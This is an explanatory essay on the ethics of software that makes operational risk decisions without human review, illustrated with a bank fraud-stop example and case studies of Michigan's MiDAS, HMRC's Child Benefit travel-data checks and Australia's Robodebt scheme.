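# Social and ethical implications of systems that make operational risk decisions without human review

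## What it means for a system to decide an operational risk alone

An operational risk decision is a step that an organisation takes to protect itself against loss from fraud, error or breakdown. For example, a bank might block a payment, a delivery platform might suspend a courier's account, a welfare office might demand money back from a claimant, or an exchange might halt trading. Employees used to take most of these steps. Organisations now leave many of them to software, and some no longer have an employee review each case before the software acts. The ethical debate about this practice concerns who is harmed by the software's mistakes, what happens to the staff, who is accountable for the result, and how much harm the software prevents.

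In an invented example, a woman uses her phone at 2:10 a.m. to send £900, the deposit on a flat, to an account she has never paid before. Her bank's software collects the amount, the hour, the identity of the phone, her past payments and the age of the receiving account. A model uses these data to score the payment from 0 to 100, with a higher score meaning that fraud is estimated to be more likely. Her payment scores 87. The bank has set the threshold for stopping payments at 80, so the software stops hers and sends her a message to ring the fraud line, which opens at eight. By then, the landlord has let the flat to someone else, and no bank employee has heard of the case.

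Many other uses follow the same steps. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes them for a loan. A machine-learning algorithm produces a model from the records of past borrowers who did and did not repay. The model estimates each new applicant's probability of repayment, and the system combines that estimate with the bank's objectives to grant or refuse the loan. A score affects people only once someone attaches an action to it, and the bank's managers do that in advance, for all customers together. Saying that the system decided alone means that nobody weighed this woman's case, although many people helped shape the policy applied to her.

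### Operational risk and the possible responses

The standard definition of operational risk comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks. The committee's *Operational risk* (2026) defines the term as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. It fits other organisations well enough, since a welfare office that overpays a claimant and a company whose servers fail both suffer operational losses.

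The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* sets how much capital banks must hold against operational losses. Its table of loss types includes theft, forgery and hacking by outsiders, as well as model errors and the misoperation of systems, so software that a bank installs against fraud is itself a source of operational risk. The standard bases its calculation on losses that the bank has incurred. For larger banks, fifteen times the average annual loss of the past ten years can enter the calculation. The woman's flat is not included unless the bank compensates her or has to pay a regulator's fine.

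An organisation that has found a risk can accept it, reduce it, transfer it or avoid it. The UK government's *The Orange Book*, a guide to risk management for public bodies, gives a slightly longer list, in which reducing a risk can mean making the event less likely or its consequences milder. For the £900 payment, the bank could accept the risk by letting the payment through, reduce it by asking for a second proof of identity, transfer it by insuring itself against fraud losses, or avoid it by refusing the payment. Software that decides alone chooses among such responses for one case at a time, within limits that managers have set.

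A response that lowers the organisation's risk may raise someone else's. The Basel Committee says banks should consider whether insurance reduces a risk, moves it to another sector or creates a new one. The same question applies to stopping a payment, which protects the bank from a fraud loss but leaves the customer to bear the consequences if the decision is wrong.

### Four arrangements of people and software

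Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled work under the sea. Operational risk decisions need only four arrangements:

- Advice: the software supplies a score or a recommendation, and an employee decides. The £900 waits until an analyst has read the file.
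- Confirmation: the software chooses the action, and an employee must approve it before it takes effect.
- Monitoring: the software acts at once, while an employee watches the stream of decisions and can step in.
- Appeal only: the software acts, and an employee looks at a case only after the person affected has asked for it.

Advice and confirmation involve prior review, meaning that a person examines the case before the decision takes effect. When people only monitor the system or hear appeals, the decision is usually solely automated, meaning that it takes effect without a person having weighed the case. An employee who monitors a thousand decisions an hour, for example, weighs hardly any of them. The legal test in Britain, as stated in the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is narrower and also requires the decision to have a significant effect on the person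 concerned.

Other schemes classify human involvement differently. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's data protection regulator (the PDPC), distinguishes a human in the loop, over the loop and out of the loop. Its "in the loop" category covers both advice and confirmation, since in both cases nothing happens without a human command. The two should have separate names because the employee's task is different in each. An analyst who receives advice has to form a view, whereas one who receives a finished decision only has to approve it, and rejecting it takes more effort and nerve.

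That difference can make a review meaningless. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a risk tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS argues that when staff accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is equivalent to an automated one and the organisation should treat it as such. Meaningful human involvement requires a reviewer with the information, time, competence and authority to change the result, and a job title or a button marked "approve" is poor evidence of any of these.

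The choice among the four arrangements is largely separate from how good the software is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can require a highly capable system to consult a person before every action, and can let a crude one run unattended on a simple task. In one of the roles they define, the user is an approver, whom the system consults only in risky situations that its designers have specified. A system can thus work under two arrangements at once. For example, it might stop payments below £1,000 by itself and send larger ones to an analyst.

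A system can also decide alone without machine learning. A bank could write a fixed rule, "stop any payment above £500 to a new account between midnight and six", and it would have caught the same deposit. The EDPS counts both systems with predefined rules and those that use AI as automated decision-making. Managers and auditors can inspect a fixed rule line by line, but Caetano and colleagues point out that they may be unable to read the rules a learning algorithm generates. Even a readable rule can rest on a false assumption for years if nobody reads it.

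Both kinds of system remove discretion at the front line. In the traditional chain that Caetano and colleagues describe, a board sets strategy, managers write rules, and front-line staff apply them, using their own judgement where the rules are unclear or do not cover the case. Automation replaces the front-line staff with developers and machines. An employee on the telephone can take into account that a landlord is waiting, but software can do so only if somebody has given it a data field for that fact.

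### False positives, false negatives and precision

Suppose that the bank's software handles 100,000 payments in one night, of which 100 are fraudulent. All the numbers are invented.

| | Software stops it | Software lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Genuine payments | 400 (false positives) | 99,500 | 99,900 |
| Total | 480 | 99,520 | 100,000 |

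A false positive is a case the system acts against although nothing is wrong. A false negative is a case it lets pass although something is wrong. Precision is the share of the cases acted against in which something is wrong. Here it is 80 out of 480, or about 17 per cent, so five of every six customers whose payments the software stopped had them stopped wrongly.

The bank could truthfully describe the same night in more flattering terms. Its software handled 99.6 per cent of all payments correctly and stopped only 0.4 per cent of the genuine ones. Precision is low because fraud is rare, so even a tiny error rate among the many genuine payments produces more false alarms than there are frauds. If 1,000 of the 100,000 payments had been fraudulent and the software had made errors at the same rates, precision would have been about two thirds. Caetano and colleagues make the same point about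 police searches of camera footage, where a very accurate face recognition system still yields many false matches when it runs across a whole city.

Measured precision also depends on whether anyone finds out which positives are false. Under the appeal-only arrangement, the bank learns of a false positive mainly when a customer complains. If only 100 of the 400 wrongly flagged customers complain and the bank counts the other 300 as fraudsters, it will calculate a precision of 79 per cent instead of 17. An organisation that removes review can therefore see few errors in the results because nobody is checking them.

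An error count does not measure how serious each error is. A higher threshold would produce fewer false positives and more false negatives, and organisations differ on which they prefer. The PDPC proposes that they weigh the probability of harm against its severity, and its other considerations include whether the harm is reversible and whether the person can obtain redress. A payment that arrives an hour late is a nuisance, but if it arrives after the person has lost a flat, releasing the money does not repair that loss.

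### The people affected, and who answers to them

Three groups have the most at stake. The people the system decides about include the woman but also her landlord, who never dealt with the bank. The staff include analysts whose reviewing work disappears and call handlers who must defend decisions they did not make and may be unable to explain. The third group is the people the system protects, such as the 80 customers whose money a thief would otherwise have taken. Any account holder can be in the first group one night and the third on another. The woman knows exactly how the software harmed her, while many of those it protects never think about it. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, reports in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) that 91 per cent of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human involvement. The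 difference in what people notice may explain part of this concern, but only part, because people can reasonably object to the absence of a hearing even where the system does more good than harm.

When something goes wrong, four questions tend to run together.

1. What caused the harm? The software's stop did, along with the threshold, the closed telephone line and the landlord's impatience. Machines and storms can cause harm as well as people can.
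2. Who is morally responsible, in the sense that blame would be fair? On the usual view this takes some understanding of what one is doing and some control over it. The likeliest candidates are the managers who chose an automatic stop and closed the telephone line overnight.
3. Who is accountable, that is, who must explain and justify the decision to someone able to impose consequences? The head of the fraud department owes such an account to the board, and the bank owes one to its regulator. The Basel Committee tells boards to establish clear lines of management responsibility and accountability for controls.
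4. Who is legally liable to pay compensation or suffer a penalty? Algorithms are not legal subjects, as Caetano and colleagues note, so liability falls on a person or an organisation, or on nobody.

Liability, accountability and blame do not always go together. A bank may be liable under its contract when nobody deserves blame, because no employee could have foreseen the fault. A manager may have to account for a decision and succeed in justifying it. A team may deserve blame for a careless threshold even though the bank's terms leave the customer without a claim. Adding an employee to the process can make responsibility less clear, because the organisation may then point to that employee when it has to explain itself. The EDPS says that human involvement should not be used to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

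### Why organisations remove review

Organisations have serious reasons for removing human review, the most obvious being speed. A thief who moves money by instant transfer may have emptied the account before an analyst opens the file. The PDPC observes that a human in the loop would be unfeasible in high-speed trading. But the need for speed is a stronger reason for an automatic stop than for leaving the stop in place until the customer complains. The bank could have held the £900 within a second and still had an analyst review it by half past two.

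The volume of payments can make it impractical to review every decision, but volume alone does not rule out reviewing the cases in which the software acts against someone. At five minutes a case, checking all 100,000 payments would take more than 8,000 hours a night, which no bank would staff. Checking the 480 that the software stopped would take 40 hours, or five analysts on an eight-hour shift.

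Five night analysts cost money, however, which customers or taxpayers ultimately pay. Automation can save large sums. The ICO cites an estimate by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that algorithms for detecting fraud in one welfare benefit could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. That estimate covers savings to the department, and a full assessment would also include the harm to claimants whom the algorithms flag by mistake.

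Consistency has the best claim to be an ethical reason for letting a system decide alone. Two analysts may treat the same payment differently, and the same analyst may treat it differently at the end of a shift. Caetano and colleagues list opinions, cognitive biases, fatigue and self-interest among the weaknesses of human deciders. The Basel Committee states that automated processes are less prone to error than manual ones, though they bring their own risks. Adding a person does not necessarily help, and the EDPS quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues that a mixed system can combine the worst of both, with people slowing the machine down and their biases making it less consistent. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes. A faulty rule stops every tenancy deposit that fits it, whereas an analyst who understands these deposits poorly delays only a few.

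Few AI systems in UK finance made decisions entirely without human review, according to the most recent figures. The ICO reports that 55 per cent of AI applications in UK finance involved some automated decision-making in 2024, but only 2 per cent of the automated uses were fully autonomous. Those figures are two years old, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes an industry moving quickly towards more autonomous systems.

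Under the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), lower-risk uses may justify lighter oversight, while uses that pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms need more formal and fail-safe processes. How much review this principle requires depends on whose risk the organisation measures. A £900 loss is trivial to a bank, so a system built around the bank's loss figures would class the woman's payment as low-risk.

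## Fraud detection in Michigan and Britain with and without checks

Two government agencies have each run similar fraud detection with and without a check on individual cases. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency left some fraud findings entirely to a computer system called MiDAS and passed others to its staff. In 2024, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), tested a search for ineligible Child Benefit claimants that included a check against payroll records. It expanded the search in 2025 and dropped the check. Both agencies got a larger share of cases wrong without the check. Neither was running an experiment, though, and other differences between the cases could explain some of the gap.

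### How MiDAS produced a fraud finding

Michigan commissioned MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, after the 2008 financial crisis. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3 per cent, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

The most detailed description of the system comes from a federal lawsuit, in the 2020 opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency wrote and a contractor coded. A fully automated case went as follows:

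1. The software compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits a claimant had drawn, and flagged any mismatch.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had opted for electronic correspondence had 10 days to reply, and people who used the post had 14.
3. If no reply arrived in time, the software recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even from a claimant who indicated that the mistake was unintentional.
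4. It issued notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand with interest and then had tax refunds intercepted. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no way of establishing it. The system treated failure to answer a questionnaire as proof, although people had ordinary reasons for not replying, and some of the plaintiffs had moved house. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped drawing benefits almost a year before the questionnaire appeared in her online account, and she admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails. The questionnaire lacked the older form's warning that failure to reply would lead to a fraud finding. MiDAS billed Cahoo for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

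The mismatch could itself be false. Employers often reported wages quarterly, while people claimed benefits weekly. Where the agency had no weekly figures, it spread the quarter's wages evenly over every week, a method that also produced false welfare debts in Australia. A waiter who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 a week for all thirteen weeks, including the seven for which he honestly claimed benefits. The agency's notice in one plaintiff's case listed wages of $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014.

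CSG, the consulting firm that suggested this averaging, had also proposed that the software recommend decisions and an examiner review them, although an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination". That reluctance was probably protecting some claimants. The agency adopted the averaging but let the software issue findings by itself, usually at night. In one plaintiff's file, cases went from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

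Employees also decided some cases, but they used the same logic trees. If a claimant had not answered the questionnaire, the rules required a finding of fraud whether an employee or the software applied them. The court therefore saw little difference for the plaintiffs between decisions made by employees and those made by the software. The shared rules also make it harder to judge the value of human review from MiDAS.

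### The state's review of its own findings

Critics of MiDAS usually cite an error rate of 93 per cent. According to the Associated Press (2017), this figure comes from an early batch of 22,427 fraud findings that the computer made alone, of which the state overturned 20,965 on review. The agency then reviewed cases in which its staff had played some part. It published interim results in May 2017 in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) and final totals that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017).

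| Who made the finding | Stage of the review | Cases reviewed | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | Interim | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer, with staff involvement | Interim | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone | Final | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | Final | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted contrast between 93 and 44 per cent therefore compares an interim figure for the computer with a final figure for the staff. The final figures are 85 per cent for the computer and 44 per cent for the staff, so precision was about 15 per cent for the computer alone and 56 per cent where an investigator took part. The agency's announcement did not explain why the computer-only group had grown from some 22,000 cases to 40,000. If the larger group includes all of the early batch, the agency overturned about 74 per cent of the remaining cases, so the early batch was worse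 than the rest.

The investigators' work may not account for the whole gap of 41 percentage points, because the agency did not send them a random selection of cases. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. The computer-only group would have included people who never saw the questionnaire. Reaching the claimant may have prevented more errors than the investigator's judgement did, and a well-designed automatic system could also have kept trying to reach people.

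Most of the errors that remained when staff were involved seem to have come from the rules. In the interim review, 72 per cent of the reversals in cases that staff had handled were due to averaging quarterly wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Employees had applied this bad rule thousands of times, much as software would have done. All other reasons combined led the agency to overturn only about 13 per cent of the cases reviewed.

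The agency said that in most of the reversed fraud findings, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In the wage-averaging cases, it withdrew the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often failed to do so, and a few people who had cheated probably benefited. MiDAS was far better at finding overpayments than its 85 per cent reversal rate suggests. But the notices accused people of deliberate deception and fined them for it, in most cases without evidence that they had intended to deceive.

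The review also covered only findings that nobody had appealed. When claimants did appeal over alleged misrepresentation, judges upheld the computer's finding in only 8 per cent of cases, dismissed 64 per cent and sent 22 per cent back to the agency, according to figures from the state's auditor general reported by the Associated Press.

The investigators' record was still poor. An agency that has to withdraw 44 per cent of its fraud findings has a serious problem, whether or not it uses a computer. The comparison is good evidence that MiDAS should not have decided cases without human review, but weaker evidence of how much a human reviewer adds, which experiments on reviewers can measure better.

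### Warnings, lawsuits and a settlement

A later ruling by the same federal court, FindLaw's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, includes testimony from a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit. He said he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency's director switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after employees told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September, the Department of Labor warned her that an automated system may not make such findings. She replied that her staff could find no such limit in the regulations, and in November the department formally found a violation. Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

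Correcting errors took longer for individuals. The Michigan Supreme Court described Grant Bauserman's case in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June, before the protest was resolved. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible all along, declared its findings void and returned the money. An appeal offers limited protection if the organisation can collect the money before the appeal is heard.

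Bauserman and others sued the state on behalf of everyone in their position. The state supreme court let the case proceed in 2019, but only for people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, as the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) explains. In July 2022 the court held, by four votes to three, that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process, which covers fair notice and a chance to be heard. The state settled for $20 million three months later, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The state had overturned almost 44,000 findings, but the news site Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people were sharing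 the money, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees.

The federal suit went less well for the claimants. By 2023 a judge had refused to let it proceed as a class action, and four plaintiffs remained. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), an appeals court then ruled that two agency supervisors were immune because they had broken no clearly established law. The four plaintiffs had received notices and had 30 days to protest before they lost any money. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. Claims against two of the contractors were still pending.

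### Travel records and Child Benefit

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the UK. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so a family that moves abroad without telling HMRC can keep receiving money for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), published in June by the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the programme HMRC started in response.

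HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which compared them with information that airlines collect from passengers before a flight. The Home Office then told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. It had warned HMRC that the data could not prove where anyone lived. The records showed an intention to travel, so a parent who cancelled a trip because of illness still appeared to have left. They also covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned, as did people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came back through Ireland over the land border.

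In the 2024 pilot, experienced compliance staff looked up each match in the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK. This took some judgement, because a pension or a job with an international employer can look like work in the UK. The check could not help the self-employed, whom PAYE does not cover. It removed 527 of 4,183 cases before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and found 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

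HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the full programme as well. When they were not available in time, it brought in temporary workers, decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Operations, analysis and policy staff made that choice at a workshop in May 2025, without formally assessing the risk to claimants.

HMRC also gave people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a form with 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC discovered only after the rollout had begun. Some parents came under suspicion over an absence that had ended before their child was born.

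HMRC suspended the benefit when it opened an enquiry, as it had in the pilot. Claimants first learned of the enquiry from a letter that announced the suspension and asked for proof of residence within a month, including travel tickets, bank statements, a school letter and a medical record. HMRC did this to 23,794 claimants between August and October 2025.

### How far staff decided the British cases

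These decisions were a borderline case of automation. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end eligibility. Employees suspended each payment by hand, following guidance, and read the evidence claimants sent before deciding whether to end the benefit. By that account, no decision was solely automated, and the data matching never determined eligibility the way MiDAS determined fraud.

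The final decisions seem to have been made by people, at least where the claimant replied. If the claimant did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit, so silence counted against people here too. The initial suspension is harder to classify. Once the payroll check was gone, the remaining checks at that stage covered matters such as whether the claimant had died, worked abroad for the Crown or was already under enquiry, and none tested whether the travel data were right. By late October HMRC was opening more than 5,000 enquiries a week, and its procedure was to suspend payment in every one. An employee carrying out such a suspension had almost nothing to weigh and lacked the information to reach a different result, so their role fell short of the meaningful involvement described earlier.

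### What happened when HMRC dropped the payroll check

Problems became obvious in mid-October, when calls from claimants rose. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month and apologised. It let people confirm their eligibility by telephone and brought back a simpler payroll check for those it had already suspended. The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as of April 2026.

| | Pilot (2024) | First rollout (2025) |
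|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Adding the second and third rows gives 14,156 people in the rollout, or 59 per cent, whose benefit HMRC suspended although it later treated them as eligible. Shares of 63 and 71 per cent had also circulated. The auditors do not discuss them, but the order in which HMRC closed the cases probably explains most of the differences. Eligible claimants tended to answer quickly. By the end of December, HMRC had closed 93 per cent of their cases and only 10 per cent of the ineligible ones, so more than nine in ten closed cases were eligible. By the end of February, with most ineligible cases closed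 as well, the share had fallen to between 63 and 65 per cent. HMRC's published figures also tend to be percentages of enquiries opened, which leaves out the people whom the pilot's payroll check had already cleared.

The missing check explains only some of the wrongful suspensions. Running it first would have spared about 5,300 people a suspension, but the other 8,800 eligible claimants would still have lost their payments. Even with the 5,327 taken out, HMRC found only 49 per cent of the remaining claimants ineligible, compared with 61 per cent in the pilot. Something else had changed, and the five-year search is one obvious possibility. HMRC points to the telephone confirmations, for which it asked for no documents. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of proof, so some of the 59 per cent found eligible may not have been.

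The check's benefit may have come mainly from consulting a second set of records, and less from the employee's judgement. HMRC trained its new staff to run the simpler version in October, and by mid-November they had cleared all 5,327 people. As in Michigan, nobody assigned cases at random and several things changed at once, so the results of neither programme can prove how many mistakes a human reviewer prevents, or that software with better data would have done worse than a person.

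### Who gained and who paid

The Michigan unemployment agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), though some of those penalties were presumably deserved. The agency refunded $20.8 million. Democratic legislators objected that this left out the late fees and court costs that families had run up in the meantime. Many of the accused had paid nothing by the time the state cleared them, so only 2,571 people were due refunds from the first 20,965 reversals. Those who had paid nothing had still lived with a fraud finding and a debt several times what they had received. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people (Associated Press, 2017).

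HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved British taxpayers £60 million gross. It had expected to save £128 million in the first year, assuming it would find about 20,500 ineligible claims, but it found around 9,500. It has not yet updated its five-year savings forecast of £366 million or calculated the cost of the corrective work, which included handling more than 22,500 calls, almost one for every enquiry.

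Little is known about how the programme affected claimants. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited for their money. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, and it cited the low figure as a sign that claimants' experience had not been so bad. The figure is weak evidence of that, because people had to complain and show a loss or distress to receive anything. Before the rollout, HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants and argued that asking every family to reconfirm its claim from time to time would be worse. That argument has some force, because the programme reached well under 1 per cent of the families who receive the benefit. But HMRC compared the programme only with a more burdensome alternative, when it could have made the programme itself gentler.

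In the second rollout, which began in March 2026 with 50 cases a week, HMRC runs the payroll check first, includes ferry and rail journeys in the travel data and gives people at least a month to reply before it suspends payments. The auditors write that HMRC "should not be deterred by this experience" from continuing, provided that it manages the risks and measures what happens to claimants as well as what it saves.

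The month's notice looks cheap. At the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, an extra month of benefit costs about £117. Had HMRC given notice to all 9,010 people it found ineligible in the first rollout, it would have paid roughly £1 million more if each had one child, and under £2 million more if each had two. It could have reclaimed some of that money. A weekly benefit, unlike an instant transfer, also leaves time to check with the recipient before stopping payments.

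## Australia's automated welfare debts and payment cancellations

The wage averaging that helped produce false fraud findings in Michigan also led to a much larger failure in Australia. From July 2015 to November 2019, the federal government used it to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits, under a scheme known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, made 57 recommendations. During the commission's hearings, another automated welfare system was unlawfully cancelling job seekers' payments, and the departments in charge had not noticed.

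### How Robodebt produced a debt

Unemployment benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but employers' reports to the tax office cover longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt turned the tax figures into debts in roughly these steps:

1. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the income on a person's tax record with the income the person had declared while on benefits.
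2. If the tax figure was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference, usually through a website.
3. If the person did not reply or could not document their earnings, the software spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights of the employment period on the record.
4. The software recalculated the benefit due in each fortnight and recorded any excess as a debt, to which it could add a 10 per cent penalty.
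5. The department collected the money, in some cases through debt collectors or by taking the person's tax refund.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total, and then loses the job. From January to June they earn nothing and claim a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. The tax record shows the A$26,000 as income for the whole year. Assume for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

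| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | none claimed | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, and the penalty raises it to A$6,435, although the person owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people tend to claim benefits when they are earning least. An annual average therefore usually overstates their income in the fortnights when they claim, so the errors mostly favoured the government.

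The person could avoid the debt by producing payslips. But the scheme covered benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Few people keep payslips from a casual job for five years or more, and some of their employers had presumably closed.

### The checks that staff used to make

Before Robodebt, the department reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the commission's text as reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). By late 2016, it was sending about that many letters a week. According to another passage, reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, compliance officers used to speak to the recipient, examine the file and use their legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt,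 the department could treat the tax figure as sufficient unless the recipient disproved it. This shifted the work to recipients, who had no power to make a former employer hand over its records.

The commission concluded that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". As in Michigan, though, adding staff would not have fixed a bad rule. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists the scheme's versions, beginning with the Pay As You Go Manual Compliance Intervention. Staff had protected people under the old process because they had the time and legal powers to find out what someone had really earned.

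Some department employees objected. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, had reservations as early as 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing (Macdonald, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, 2023). Karen Harfield, a general manager, testified that by about September 2016 she knew the department was averaging the income of more people than it had intended (The New Daily, *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul*, 2022). Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in 2017 that the new process ignored evidence that officers would once have checked. Managers had meanwhile told staff in local offices to send people who disputed a debt back to the website. Other employees told the royal commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and Macdonald notes that some left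 the public service.

### The legal advice

Australian law let the government recover a benefit only if it could show that the person had not been entitled to it, and entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income. Average income does not show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, pointed out that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal still went to Cabinet in 2015, presented as a savings measure that needed no change in the law.

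The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found in March 2026 that this was partly the result of deception. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission. Information Age reports that he knew about the 2014 advice. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. Such outside checks have limited value if the investigator must rely on what the department chooses to disclose.

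Doubts about the debts' legality came up again in 2018, when an outside law firm gave Social Services draft advice that they had no legal basis. The department left the advice in draft. The scheme continued averaging incomes until November 2019, more than four years after it began. That month, the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient, that her debt was invalid.

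### What it cost

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, or roughly A$4,000 each. The New Daily (2024) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million of this. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, which may include people whose reviews did not lead to a debt.

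These totals leave out much of the harm. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, told Michael West Media that she lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017 (*‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026). The Royal Commission wrote that Robodebt made many people "feel like criminals" and traumatised them on the chance that they might owe money. Several suicides have been linked to the scheme. The commission estimated that it also cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved.

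### Who answered for Robodebt

The government settled a class action in 2020. Most of the A$1.8 billion usually reported as the settlement's value was refunds and debts that the government stopped pursuing. Compensation came to A$112 million, or less than A$300 a person, before legal costs. Lawyers later reopened the case with evidence that the Royal Commission had uncovered, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million of public money, subject to court approval.

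Inquiries examined the conduct of 16 public servants and found that 12 had breached the public service's code of conduct. Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services, committed 12 of the breaches, according to The New Daily. They included failing to seek legal advice, failing to respond adequately to whistleblowers and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny. She had already left the public service, so the commissioner could not demote or fine her.

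The NACC examined six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two, Withnell and Wilson. It judged that there was too little admissible evidence to refer either to prosecutors. Its power to make witnesses answer had helped to establish what happened, but key admissions obtained this way could not be used in a criminal trial.

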